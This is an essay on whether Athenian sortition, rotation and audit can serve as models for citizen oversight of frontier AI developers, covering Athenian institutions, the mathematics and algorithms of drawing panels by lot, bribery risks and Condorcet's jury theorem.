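# Sortition, rotation and audit as models for public oversight of frontier AI

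## What overseers of AI developers have to do, and how Athens ran its offices

Sortition is the choice of the members of a public body by lottery. In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens filled most of its public offices this way. It combined the lottery with rotation (short, fixed terms of office, with limits on serving again) and audit (an examination of someone's conduct or accounts by people independent of them, usually after the fact). Modern states still use all three, though seldom together. Courts draw juries by lot, constitutions limit terms of office, and accountants audit companies. A newer use of the lottery is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people drawn by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Such assemblies set the terms for Ireland's referendums on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, as Melissa Lane notes in *Democracy*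 (2024), a lecture on ancient models of popular control.

The companies that build the most advanced AI pose a problem of public control similar to the one Athens had with its officials. In both cases, a few people make decisions for many, and know more about those decisions than the people who live with them. An important difference is that Athens audited its own officials, who had taken up public posts and answered to the city for them, while AI developers are private companies.

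### The developers and the dispute over who should oversee them

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers tend to define the frontier by ability. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems at the current cutting edge or slightly beyond it. Legislators want a measurable threshold, and California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses computing power. According to the law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Further duties apply once the developer's revenue passes $500 million a year. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, estimates that the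 law covers roughly five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told CBS News in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied "No one. Honestly, no one," as Fortune (2025) reported. Three months later, in an interview that Fortune (2026) covered, he said power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident." His answer about elections is true, although he has a commercial interest in how people see the industry, and some in Silicon Valley think he exaggerates AI's dangers to help his business. He proposes regulation, which leaves open who should do the regulating.

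Proposals differ on who should do this work. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American plans for governing AI. OpenAI's 2023 plan gave most of the work to the company's own teams and to a deployment board it shared with Microsoft, and invited outside specialists to test models. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which three advocacy groups published the same year, relied on federal agencies, Congress and independent auditors with full access to the developers' data, and it put the burden of showing compliance on the companies. As Narayanan and colleagues describe them, neither plan gives a task to a body of ordinary citizens. California had a similar argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before SB 53 passed, and California Assembly committee staff called SB 53 "very light-touch", with its emphasis on what developers must publish.

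Much of the difficulty is that outsiders know less than the developer. A developer has the training data, the model's internal settings and its own test results. Outsiders see only what the company publishes or agrees to show them, which is why the advocacy groups asked for full access. An overseer who relies on the developer's account can check very little, and even one with full access needs the skill to use it.

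### Three tasks of oversight

"Oversight" is a loose word for at least three tasks, and the case for involving ordinary citizens is different for each.

One task of overseers is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research but also make it somewhat easier for a few people to attack computer networks. Somebody has to decide whether the company may release it, and on what conditions. Engineers can estimate both effects, but their estimates don't determine how much danger some people should bear for the benefit of others. The people who would bear it have an obvious claim to a say in the decision.

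Overseers also have to find out what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to break them, and whether the company ran the tests it described. This takes access and technical skill, and choosing overseers fairly does not make their findings correct.

Overseers also have to judge conduct afterwards, deciding whether a company kept to the law and its own promises, and what should follow if it did not. Judges need independence from the company, a standard to judge its conduct by, and the facts, which other people can gather for them. Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, is a constant danger in all three tasks. For example, a tester who depends on a developer for access and fees has a reason to soften their findings.

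The tasks of oversight can easily end up with the same organizations. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, the company and its partner evaluated the models, decided whether to deploy them and answered for the results, while outsiders helped only with finding facts. Athens divided comparable powers among several bodies, most of which drew their members by lot.

### How Athens governed itself

The fullest ancient description of Athenian government is *The Athenian Constitution*, which Aristotle or his students wrote about the system of the 320s BC. It shows that the Athenian "people" were a minority of the inhabitants. Citizens had to have two citizen parents, and women, slaves and resident foreigners were excluded from the Assembly, the Council and the courts. If a court rejected a young man's claim to citizenship because it found he was not free-born, the city sold him into slavery.

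Estimates of Athens' population are uncertain. Lane gives about a quarter of a million inhabitants at the city's peak in the mid-fifth century, of whom some 60,000, roughly one in four, were men with full citizen rights. Athens had fewer citizens in the fourth century. Hansen (2006), a historian of Athenian democracy, argues for at least 30,000 adult male citizens, while others hold to about 20,000. One surviving ancient count gives 21,000 Athenians, 10,000 resident foreigners and 400,000 slaves, but the Cambridge chapter *Population Size 2* reports general agreement that the figure for slaves is far too high. Slavery matters to any comparison because slaves' labour helped give citizens time for politics. The French writer Benjamin Constant argued in 1819 that, for this reason, a commercial society could not copy Athens.

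The Assembly was the central body, open to all adult male citizens. It met about forty times a year and voted on war, the grain supply, laws and foreign business. At one meeting in every four, it also voted on whether current officials were doing their duty and should continue. Few citizens attended until the city began paying them to. Few of those who attended spoke, and those who did were mostly wealthy and well known. In Lane's account, ordinary Athenians exercised power by choosing which speaker's advice to follow.

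The Assembly could vote only on business that the Council of 500 had considered first. The Athenians drew the Council's members by lot every year, fifty from each of ten tribes, which were artificial groupings that mixed people from the city and the countryside. Each tribe's fifty took a turn of 35 or 36 days as a standing committee. The committee's president, also drawn by lot, held the public seal and the keys to the treasury and archives for one night and one day, and could never hold the post again. The Council supervised shipbuilding, inspected public buildings and judged nearly all officials, especially those who handled money.

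The Council's judgements were open to appeal. It had once been able to put citizens to death on its own authority, until a fellow citizen insisted on a trial for a man named Lysimachus, who was awaiting execution. A court acquitted him, and the people took the power away from the Council. They also moved decisions on building plans from the Council to a jury drawn by lot, because they thought the Council had shown favouritism. Aristotle approved of the general shift towards larger bodies because small ones "are more open to corruption", whether by money or by influence. This early argument about capture concerned a body of 500 people who were themselves chosen by lot, so random selection had evidently not been enough to prevent the problem.

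Appeals went to the people's courts, whose jurors were citizens over thirty with no debts to the state. Jurors were chosen and assigned to courts by lot, and there were no professional judges. A private suit went before 201 jurors, or 401 if the sum was large, and the jury's vote was final. Jurors received three obols a day, which let poor men serve.

Officials handled day-to-day administration, usually in boards of ten with one member from each tribe. They ran markets, roads, prisons and festivals, and received taxes. *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens* (Hansen 1980) puts their number at about 700 a year. Earlier historians had put it at about 350, roughly the total of the boards that Aristotle describes. Hansen found at least 90 more officials in inscriptions and speeches, and inferred another one or two hundred from the state sanctuaries that somebody must have managed.

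The Athenians elected about one official in twelve. These were the ten generals and the other military officers, the treasurer of the military fund, the managers of the festival fund and the superintendent of the water supply. They chose the rest by lot. Most officials served for one year and could hold a given office only once, but councillors could serve twice, and generals could serve as often as they were elected. Allotted and elected officials alike had to pass an examination (the dokimasia) before taking office and an audit (the euthynai) on leaving it.

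Athens had about 1,200 places to fill each year, including the 500 on the council, so a large part of the citizen body served. Assuming 21,000 citizens, Hansen estimated in 1980 that more than 5 per cent of them held office in any given year, and about 8 per cent of those over thirty, the minimum age for office. With the 30,000 citizens he later defended, the shares are 4 per cent and a little under 6 per cent. Either way, an Athenian who wanted a turn in office could expect to get one.

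### Why the lot counted as democratic

Herodotus, the fifth-century BC historian, stages a debate among Persian nobles about the best form of government. In A. D. Godley's 1920 translation, Otanes argues for popular rule, saying that it "determines offices by lot, and holds power accountable", and that it deliberates in public. Lane translates the second phrase more specifically, as subjecting office to audit. Otanes does not mention elections. Most later objections to lay bodies are versions of the reply from Megabyzus, who prefers oligarchy, that a ruler at least acts with knowledge, whereas the people have never learned what is best and rush at things blindly.

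Aristotle gives the reasoning in the *Politics*, in passages that Lane sets out. Democrats start from liberty, which to them ideally means having no ruler. But a city needs rulers, and no citizen has a better claim to rule than another, so the next best thing is for everyone to rule and be ruled in turn. Taking turns requires short terms and a way of choosing that does not rank people, such as the lot. Election does rank them, because voters choose the man they judge best for the post. Athenians therefore thought it leaned towards oligarchy, the rule of the few. The generals and financial officials they elected did come overwhelmingly from the rich.

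Aristotle wrote that democracies fill all offices by lot except "those which require experience and skill". An anonymous critic of Athens, known as the Old Oligarch, remarked that the common people did not want to be made generals by lot, because they knew they did better by leaving command to the most capable men. But if the Assembly voted a general out mid-term, a court of ordinary jurors tried him. The Athenians did not think jurors needed military skill to judge a general.

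In overseeing AI developers, the Athenian exception covers most of the work of establishing facts about a model. The democratic argument for the lot fits better with deciding how much risk is acceptable, where no one's stake counts for more than anyone else's, and with judging conduct afterwards. Part of that argument weakens in a large population. If a country of 50 million draws a panel of 100, each person has one chance in 500,000 of a seat, so the lot is still impartial but hardly anyone gets a turn. Lane cautions that the choice between lot and election mattered less in Athens than one might think, because both kinds of official served briefly and under the control of everyone else.

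### Officials and private companies

That control applied to people who held office. Hansen reconstructs the legal test of an official from a speech by the fourth-century politician Aeschines. An official was a citizen over thirty who had been chosen by lot or by show of hands, had passed the examination before taking office, served for more than thirty days and was liable to audit at the end. A rich citizen who paid for and commanded a warship did not count as an official, however much the city relied on him. According to Aeschines, the law spelled out the test because people tried to escape its restrictions by claiming that their post was not an office.

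An AI developer could justly make that plea. Its power comes from investors, engineers and customers, and no assembly granted that power or can refuse to renew it. Nobody swore an oath and no term ends, so there is no natural date for an audit. The authority to examine a developer has to come from legislation or from the company's consent, which the company can withdraw. Lane proposes boards of citizen auditors drawn by lot for today's public officials and public bodies, to which the Athenian reasoning still applies.

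Rotation transfers badly to AI oversight for a related reason. Athens rotated the officials under oversight as well as their overseers, so a dishonest market commissioner left office within a year even if nobody caught him. With AI developers, only the overseers would rotate, while the companies would remain and keep gaining experience.

Athens offers a closer precedent in its regulation of private trade. Thirty-five grain commissioners, ordinary citizens drawn by lot to serve for a year, checked that millers and bakers charged prices in line with the cost of grain and sold loaves of the proper weight. The city inspected these traders even though, like AI developers, they had never held office. But a commissioner could check a loaf himself with a set of scales, while finding out what a frontier model can do takes specialists, time and access that the developer controls.

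## How a panel is drawn by lot

The Athenians drew their jurors and many of their officials with the kleroterion, a stone slab with columns of slots cut into its face and a tube attached. In Aristotle's account of the draw for the people's courts, each juror owned a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme (the village or city district he belonged to) and one of ten letters, which split the jurors of each tribe into ten sections of about equal size. On a court day he went to his tribe's entrance and dropped his ticket into the chest with his letter on it. An attendant shook the chests, and the presiding magistrate pulled one ticket from each. The owners of those ten tickets then had to slot the others into the columns, one column for each section. Aristotle explains that the Athenians chose these men by lot because anyone who did the job every time might tamper with the result.

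Each tribe had two machines with five columns, so each row held tickets from five different sections. The magistrate loaded the tube with black and white balls, one for each row, and released them one at a time. The part that released the balls has not survived, so how it worked is a guess. If the ball was white, all five men in the row served; if it was black, all five went home. If 200 men filled 40 rows and the courts needed 50 of them, the magistrate used 10 white balls and 30 black ones, and each man had a one in four chance of serving.

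Each man had an equal chance of being chosen, but the chances were not independent, because men whose tickets were in the same row always served together or not at all. Drawing by row also gave every section on the machine the same number of places. If each column instead held the tickets of one tribe, a single white ball could fill a board of ten with one man from every tribe. The kleroterion was therefore an early form of stratified lottery, a random draw constrained so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits.

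In Athens, the lot seems to have spread offices more evenly across the territory than voting did. *From the Whole Citizen Body?* (Taylor 2007) compares two posts whose holders were mostly wealthy, the elected generals and the treasurers of sacred funds, who were chosen by lot. About a quarter of citizens belonged to demes in or near the city. Of 111 generals whose deme is known, 41 came from that area, compared with the 28 expected from an even spread. Of 250 treasurers, 67 came from it, compared with an expected 63, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taylor acknowledges that personal prominence and repeated terms may also have favoured generals from the city.

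### What chance alone does to a panel

Suppose a lottery could pick a panel straight from the whole population, and everyone it picked agreed to serve. On average the panel would match the population in every respect, including those nobody had thought to measure, but any single panel would miss by some amount. If a share p of the population has a trait and the panel has n seats, the share of seats held by people with that trait varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of

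√(p(1 − p)/n).

The size of the population does not affect the standard error as long as the population is much larger than the panel. If half the population are women, the standard error on a panel of 100 is 5 percentage points, so about 19 draws in 20 would seat between 40 and 60 women. Halving the error takes four times as many members.

A small group may get no seats. If a group makes up a share s of the population, each seat has a 1 − s chance of going to someone outside it, so the chance that the group gets none of the n seats is (1 − s)^n. A group that makes up 3 per cent of the population is missing from about 5 per cent of panels of 100 and about 30 per cent of panels of 40.

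A faction that hopes to win control by luck faces much longer odds. If it holds 30 per cent of the pool, it can expect 30 seats out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4.6, and it needs 51 for a majority. The chance of that is the sum, for every k from 51 to 100, of

C(100, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of 100. It comes to about 9 in a million, or 1 in 110,000. A faction close to half the pool has a much better chance, as the last column below shows.

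| Panel size | Standard deviation, 50% trait | 3% group has no seat | 30% faction wins a majority | 45% faction wins a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | 30% | 1 in 400 | 21% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5% | 1 in 110,000 | 13% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1 in 4 million | practically nil | 1% |

A vote of 52 to 48 on a panel of 100 is weak evidence of what most of the public would have decided, but a vote of 80 to 20 is strong evidence if the panel was drawn at random.

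### Invitations and volunteers

Modern organisers cannot make people serve, so they rarely get a purely random panel. They first invite thousands of people at random, then hold a stratified lottery among those who volunteer.

Organisers need a list of people to invite, and most lists leave somebody out. (Which population the list should cover is a harder question for a global panel.) *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Nordic countries have central population registers, which make it easy to give everyone an equal chance. Organisers in Britain and the United States use postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and, among others, Hispanic and non-English-speaking households. In Germany each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers must ask each one for access. For a national assembly on nutrition, they wanted to send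 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities and still give every resident the same chance, which was possible only if they chose the municipalities at random too. A town with a thousandth of the population should get 20 letters on average, which it does if it has an 8 per cent chance of getting 250 letters and otherwise gets none. The calculation is more complicated for small towns, because many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers contact more than about a tenth of their residents. The organisers of another German assembly set a limit of 2 per cent, according to Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works*, so that one family or circle of friends could not represent a whole town.

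Most people who are invited to join a panel do not accept. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives typical response rates of 2 to 5 per cent. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform sent out 23,034 invitations and got 1,715 responses, a little over 7 per cent. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives a higher average of 15 per cent across all countries and types of assembly, ranging from 4 per cent for large and demanding assemblies to 30 per cent in a couple of exceptional cases. A panel that had to learn how frontier AI models work would probably be demanding, with a response rate near the low end.

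Recruiting a panel by lot can take thousands of invitations. For a 2026 assembly on local government's use of AI in Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, the organisers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses to fill a panel of 40, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. They combined the voter file with tax records, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, so a resident who appeared in neither could not get a letter. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported that 29 residents took part. That is about one for every 500 letters.

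Low response would do little harm if the people who accepted were typical, but they are not. Flanigan and colleagues note that college graduates, for example, tend to be over-represented among volunteers, and The Living Library's article adds the socially advantaged, the partisan and the self-confident. Even a modest difference in willingness changes the pool a great deal. If a group with population share s accepts at rate a and everyone else at rate b, its share of the pool is

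s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

Suppose a faction with strong views on AI makes up 8 per cent of the public. If 15 per cent of its members accept an invitation to join the pool and 3 per cent of other people do, it will make up about 30 per cent of the pool. It will almost certainly not win a majority of 100 seats drawn by lot, but it will get about 30, compared with 8 if seats matched its share of the public.

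### Quotas and the choice of a panel

Organisers correct the skew with quotas, such as a rule that a panel of 40 must contain between 19 and 21 women. Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of 10 must have four graduates and six non-graduates to match the population. Each graduate then has a 5 per cent chance of selection (4/80), and each non-graduate has a 30 per cent chance (6/20).

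When quotas cover only one trait, they determine each volunteer's chance of selection. Real assemblies set quotas on several traits at once, and many different lotteries can satisfy them, some much fairer than others. Older software added members one at a time, picking at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues tested a widely used program of this kind, which they call LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of a seat. These were mostly people with several over-represented traits at once, who would probably have had almost no chance in any pool for that assembly.

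Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels. It starts from a few panels that meet every quota and calculates how often to draw each one so that the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected is as high as possible. Then it looks for another valid panel that would improve the result, adds it to the list and recalculates, until no further panel would help. If several solutions give the same lowest chance, LEXIMIN takes the one with the best second-lowest chance, and so on. The computer then draws one panel from the list with the calculated odds. There are far too many possible panels to list them all, but a theorem of geometry guarantees that a short list is enough to reach the fairest result.

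In the biggest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. LEGACY gave the least favoured volunteer a chance of at most 0.03 per cent, while LEXIMIN gave 2.6 per cent. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of what it would have been if every volunteer had had an equal chance. This fairness extends only to volunteers, since people who never answer the letter have no chance under any algorithm.

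LEXIMIN also let organisers hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned its output into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, then chose one by drawing three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them to check their odds. Organisers who wanted to stack the panel would have had to do it earlier, through the choice of quotas or the invitation list.

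Quotas correct imbalances in the traits they cover, as far as people report those traits truthfully, but do much less about other imbalances. In the example of the AI faction, quotas on age, sex and education would leave its 30 per cent share of the pool almost untouched if its members resembled everyone else on those traits. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, argues that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for a very unrepresentative pool. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* accepts that selection with quotas still favours people who are interested and available, but finds that it brings a forum closer to a mirror image of society. It recommends paying for lost income and for child and elder care. Another remedy is to invite more people from groups that seldom answer.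 Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its 30,000 letters to people in the lowest-income postcodes.

Organisers can also set quotas on opinions. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav et al., 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. A quota on attitudes to AI would deal with the faction directly, if its members disclosed their views.

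### False answers and predictable panels

Volunteers usually report their own traits, and quotas give some of them a reason to lie. In the example above, a graduate who claimed to be a non-graduate would raise their chance of being selected from 5 per cent to about 29 per cent (6/21). Document checks could catch that lie, but not a lie about someone's opinions.

LEXIMIN makes the problem worse. It raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, so a volunteer who guesses which rare combination of traits the algorithm needs can claim it and become certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, looked for a rule that controls both ends. An earlier rule, which minimised the highest chance, had resisted lying well but often left many volunteers with no chance at all. Their rule, Goldilocks, picks the lottery that minimises

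highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance,

where γ sets how much weight the lowest chance gets. With γ = 1, a perfectly equal lottery scores 2, and the graduate example scores 30/10 + 10/5 = 5. They proved that, if every combination of traits in the pool has many holders, a group of c liars in a pool of n cannot raise any member's chance by more than an amount proportional to √c/n. A larger pool is thus a defence in itself. On real data, Goldilocks came close to the best possible lowest and highest chances in most cases.

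Another weakness of LEXIMIN and Goldilocks is that their short lists allow only a few panels to come up, and some volunteers nearly always appear together, like neighbours in a kleroterion row. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead makes every valid panel equally likely. Its method gives the same result as picking the right number of volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel fails. Redrawing until a panel passed would take far too long in practice, so the algorithm counts the valid panels and uses the counts to guide the draw. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

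They also tested how well panels match the population on traits without quotas, by dropping the quotas for one trait at a time and checking whether panels still met them. In many cases no panel on the short lists met the dropped quotas, so the chance of drawing one that did was zero. The fully random draw did better, and under certain assumptions about the pool it resists false reporting as well as any method can. But it is less fair to individuals, because the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4 per cent, against 8.0 per cent for LEXIMIN. A version that keeps LEXIMIN's selection chances and is otherwise as random as possible avoids most of this trade-off, but it is slow and finished in the time allowed on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

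### When members drop out

Some members drop out after the draw, often just before the first meeting or by not turning up. Assos and colleagues studied 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with the least education or without permanent housing. Dropouts therefore bring back part of the skew that quotas removed. Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will leave. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates that best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, this method gave better representation than the usual rules of thumb, with fewer alternates.

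That method treats dropouts as independent and ignores fairness between volunteers. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, point out that bad weather or a communication failure can keep many members away at once. They choose the panel as if an adversary would pick the most damaging pattern of dropouts within set limits, while keeping each volunteer's chance of selection between a minimum and a maximum. Panels chosen to guard against extreme errors in the dropout estimates generally did worse than panels chosen with too little protection against such errors.

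### Bribery before and after the draw

Choosing people by lot makes bribery difficult because nobody knows in advance who will decide. Athens took this further than any modern assembly. After the kleroterion had picked the day's jurors, each man drew a counter that assigned him to a court, and an attendant gave him a staff in that court's colour, so that it would show if he entered another. Lots also assigned the magistrates to the courts, and picked the jurors who ran the water clock and counted the votes. Aristotle says this was to stop anyone from choosing the jurors in a particular court. The jurors voted with bronze ballots that had either a pierced or a solid stem, and covered the stem with a hand so that the litigants could not see which they used. A briber could neither tell in advance whom to pay nor check afterwards that the man had voted as agreed. Ancient writers still accused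 at least two men, Anytos and Ergokles, of trying to bribe juries.

The lot gave much less protection against corruption when few people took part in it. Athens once shared out some of its allotted offices among the demes, and the demes sold them. Aristotle does not explain how, but he reports that the city responded by drawing these officials from the whole tribe. A tribe had two or three thousand citizens, and a deme only a small fraction of that. The demes continued to supply the dockyard guards and the members of the Council of 500. The orator Aeschines accused his rival Demosthenes of paying fellow demesmen not to stand for the Council, so that the lot would fall on him. A rival's accusation proves little about Demosthenes, but the method is plausible. When only a handful of men want a seat, one of them can pay the others to withdraw and be the only candidate left. Taylor infers from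 the change of rule that there was less opportunity for this kind of corruption when officials were drawn from the whole tribe.

Modern pools of several hundred volunteers are harder to bribe. With 1,000 volunteers for 100 seats, a briber would have to pay about 500 people before the draw for a roughly even chance of a majority. After the draw, 51 would be enough. Athenian jurors were safe from bribery after the draw because they voted the same day, while members of a modern assembly often wait months between selection and the first meeting. A panel that spent half a year deciding whether an AI developer could release a model would be exposed to bribery, as the Athenian Council was during its members' year of service. The developer could offer members jobs or consulting work instead of cash. Organisers could keep the names secret. They could also train a larger panel and draw the voting members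 on the day of the decision, but they would then have to train several times as many people as would vote.

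## How randomly chosen bodies pool what people know

A lottery can produce a panel that resembles the public and is hard to bribe. But if most of the public know little about a subject, most of the panel will too. One reply is that a group can know far more than any of its members if they have reason to share what they know. Josiah Ober, a classicist and political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens* that Athens outdid rival cities partly because it was better at bringing together what its citizens knew. One of his main examples is the Council of 500.

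He thinks a large group needs three things to pool what its members know. People must have a reason to share their knowledge, since knowledge that few others have is often worth more to its owner if kept secret. Sharing it must take little time or effort. The group must also be able to tell which information and which experts are relevant to the question.

### A councillor from Prasiai

Cleisthenes, the politician who reorganised Athens after the popular uprising of 508 BC, created the ten tribes on which the Council was based. Each tribe drew about a third of its members from the coast, a third from the inland farming country and a third from in and around the city. The tribe Pandionis had four coastal demes, four inland and three in the city. Each deme sent a fixed number of councillors based on its population. In Pandionis, two large demes sent 11 men each and two tiny ones sent one each.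 Prasiai, a village on the east coast with fewer than 200 adult male citizens, sent three.

Ober follows an imaginary councillor from Prasiai, whom he calls Poseidippos, through a year in office. The men of Prasiai have known each other all their lives, and know who is reliable and what each is good at. Sociologists call such links strong ties, meaning that a person's friends are also friends with one another. News spreads quickly inside such a group but seldom gets in or out. Separate groups connect through weak ties, friendships between people whose other friends do not know each other.

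Poseidippos knows only two of the other 49 men in his tribe's delegation when he arrives. He has to work closely with all of them, especially during the delegation's turn as standing committee, when a third of its members are on duty day and night. He is poor and cannot offer large dowries for his daughters, so he gains by becoming useful to as many people as possible. He gets to know potters from the city and olive farmers from the hills, who can now reach each other through him. Other councillors see the advantage and do the same, first within their own delegations and then between them. Each man also has friends at home, so the Council can find out much of what the villages know. Because the members change every year, no group of long-serving members can control the agenda.

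The deme quotas would have mixed men from the coast, inland and the city even if the demes had elected their councillors instead of choosing them by lot. Random selection probably added men who were not already prominent, and they had the most to gain from new contacts.

Ober acknowledges that Poseidippos is a thought experiment, since no councillor's account of his year survives. But Ober can check one prediction of his theory, that political activity should have spread to poorer and more distant citizens as they gained experience. He cites the historian Claire Taylor's study of about 2,200 politically active Athenians. Wealthy men, some 4 per cent of the population, made up 19 per cent of the group in the fifth century BC and 11 per cent in the fourth. The share from demes near the city, which had about a quarter of all citizens, fell from 58 to 31 per cent. Ober claims only that these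 figures are consistent with his model, and pay for public service could have had the same effect.

### The naval-station decree

In 325/4 BC, the Assembly sent a fleet to found a colony and naval station in the Adriatic, partly to protect grain ships from Etruscan pirates. In an essay for Boston Review, Ober counts some 14 bodies that had a part in the venture. The decree survives on stone, and Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about colonising expedition to the Adriatic* translates it. These were the main participants:

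| Who | How they got the post | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyard supervisors | Lot | Hand over ships and equipment |
| Trierarchs (rich men who paid for and commanded warships) | Appointment | Bring the ships to the jetty, ready to sail |
| A general | Election | Handle trierarchs' pleas for exemption |
| Court presidents | Lot | Convene juries of 201 to hear the pleas |
| Treasurers of Athena | Lot | Pay the jurors |
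| Scrutineer and assistants | Lot | Condemn anyone who failed in his duty |
| Ten despatchers | Election | Supervise the sailing, under the Council |
| Council of 500 | Lot | Supervise the whole operation |

The first trierarch to bring his ship to the jetty won a gold crown worth 500 drachmas, and the next two won crowns worth 300 and 200. Anyone who failed to carry out his part, "whether official or private citizen", owed 10,000 drachmas, and scrutineers who did not condemn him owed the money themselves. The Council had to meet on the jetty until the fleet left. It could vote on anything the decree had overlooked, but could not undo what the Assembly had decided.

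The Council needed to know whether the warships were at the jetty and ready to sail, not how to rig them. Its members could see this for themselves or ask someone to check. The trierarchs had to find riggers, rowers and a steersman, and a crown went to those who found good ones fastest. The decree is therefore better evidence that amateurs could coordinate skilled people than that they pooled the skills.

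The decree is also only a plan. Demosthenes complained in 351 BC that Athens' naval preparations were disorderly and its fleets left too late, and the historian David Pritchard blames lawsuits by rich men trying to avoid paying for a ship. Gabrielsen (2026) disputes this in *Fleet Dispatches in Fourth-Century BC Athens*. He notes that Demosthenes was promoting a naval reform of his own, and that the decree allowed little time for delay, since the courts heard pleas for exemption on the 2nd and 5th of the month and the ships were due before the 10th. The Council also used its power to fill gaps, adding another ship to the fleet. Gabrielsen makes a good case that the system was well organised, though that leaves open whether professionals would have run it better.

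### Whether pooled knowledge made Athens succeed

Ober argues more broadly that Athens flourished because of such institutions. He compared hundreds of Greek city-states on size, fame, international activity, public building and how often their coins turn up in ancient hoards. Athens came out well ahead of its main rivals, Syracuse and Sparta, according to David Runciman's review of Ober's 2008 book, *Democracy and Knowledge*, in the *London Review of Books*. Ober also found that, over about 300 years of Athenian history, increases in political participation came before increases in what the state could do.

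In *Liberty was Born from Endless Meetings*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that Athens prospered and that its democracy was genuine, but thinks Ober has not shown that the democracy caused the prosperity. He points out that the measures are rough and that institutions changed slowly. Athens, which he calls "the Dubai of Hellas", may have been rich because of its silver mines, its location and the tendency of trade to go where trade already is, and may have been able to afford an inefficient democracy as a result.

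Ober argues that Athens was similar to its rivals in climate, location and culture, and that resources alone do not bring success (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, *Democracy and Knowledge*, 2009). In 483 BC the Assembly could have given each citizen ten drachmas from newly discovered silver, but it built 200 warships instead, and three years later the fleet defeated the Persians at Salamis. Athens also recovered in the fourth century without its former empire. Runciman is only partly persuaded. He suggests that the Persian threat made the choice easier, and that silver may have helped democracy as much as democracy helped Athens use its silver, because the new income eased the conflict between rich and poor.

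Comparing city-states cannot show how much of Athens' success was due to the Council. Ober, who has information on the constitutions of about 200 of them, found that tyranny usually went with worse performance, but that some democracies did much better than others. This suggests that democracy alone does not explain Athens' success, and that its particular institutions may have contributed. But to separate their effect from that of silver, he would need a city with similar mines and a different constitution, and Runciman describes Athens as the only city-state that could dig its wealth out of the ground. Even a perfect comparison would show only the effect of the constitution as a whole.

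Shalizi's second objection matters more for modern panels. Ober treats deciding what to do as a matter of collecting information that people already have. Hard problems often require ideas that nobody has yet, and Ober says little about how a group comes up with them. Shalizi thinks Ober misses democracy's strength in developing new ideas, since people who could not devise a plan themselves can often see how to improve one.

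### What a majority vote can add

The simplest mathematical case for large groups concerns voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number n of people vote. Each has the same probability p of being right, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

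C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

If people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. When each person is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 57 per cent of the time in a group of three, about 84 per cent in a group of 101 and about 99 per cent in a group of 501. When each person is right only 45 per cent of the time, a larger group makes the majority less likely to be right. It is right 16 per cent of the time in a group of 101 and about 1 per cent in a group of 501.

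Expanding a panel chosen by lottery does not make its members less capable on average. If a committee instead starts with the most capable people and then expands, the newcomers may be worse judges and lower its accuracy.

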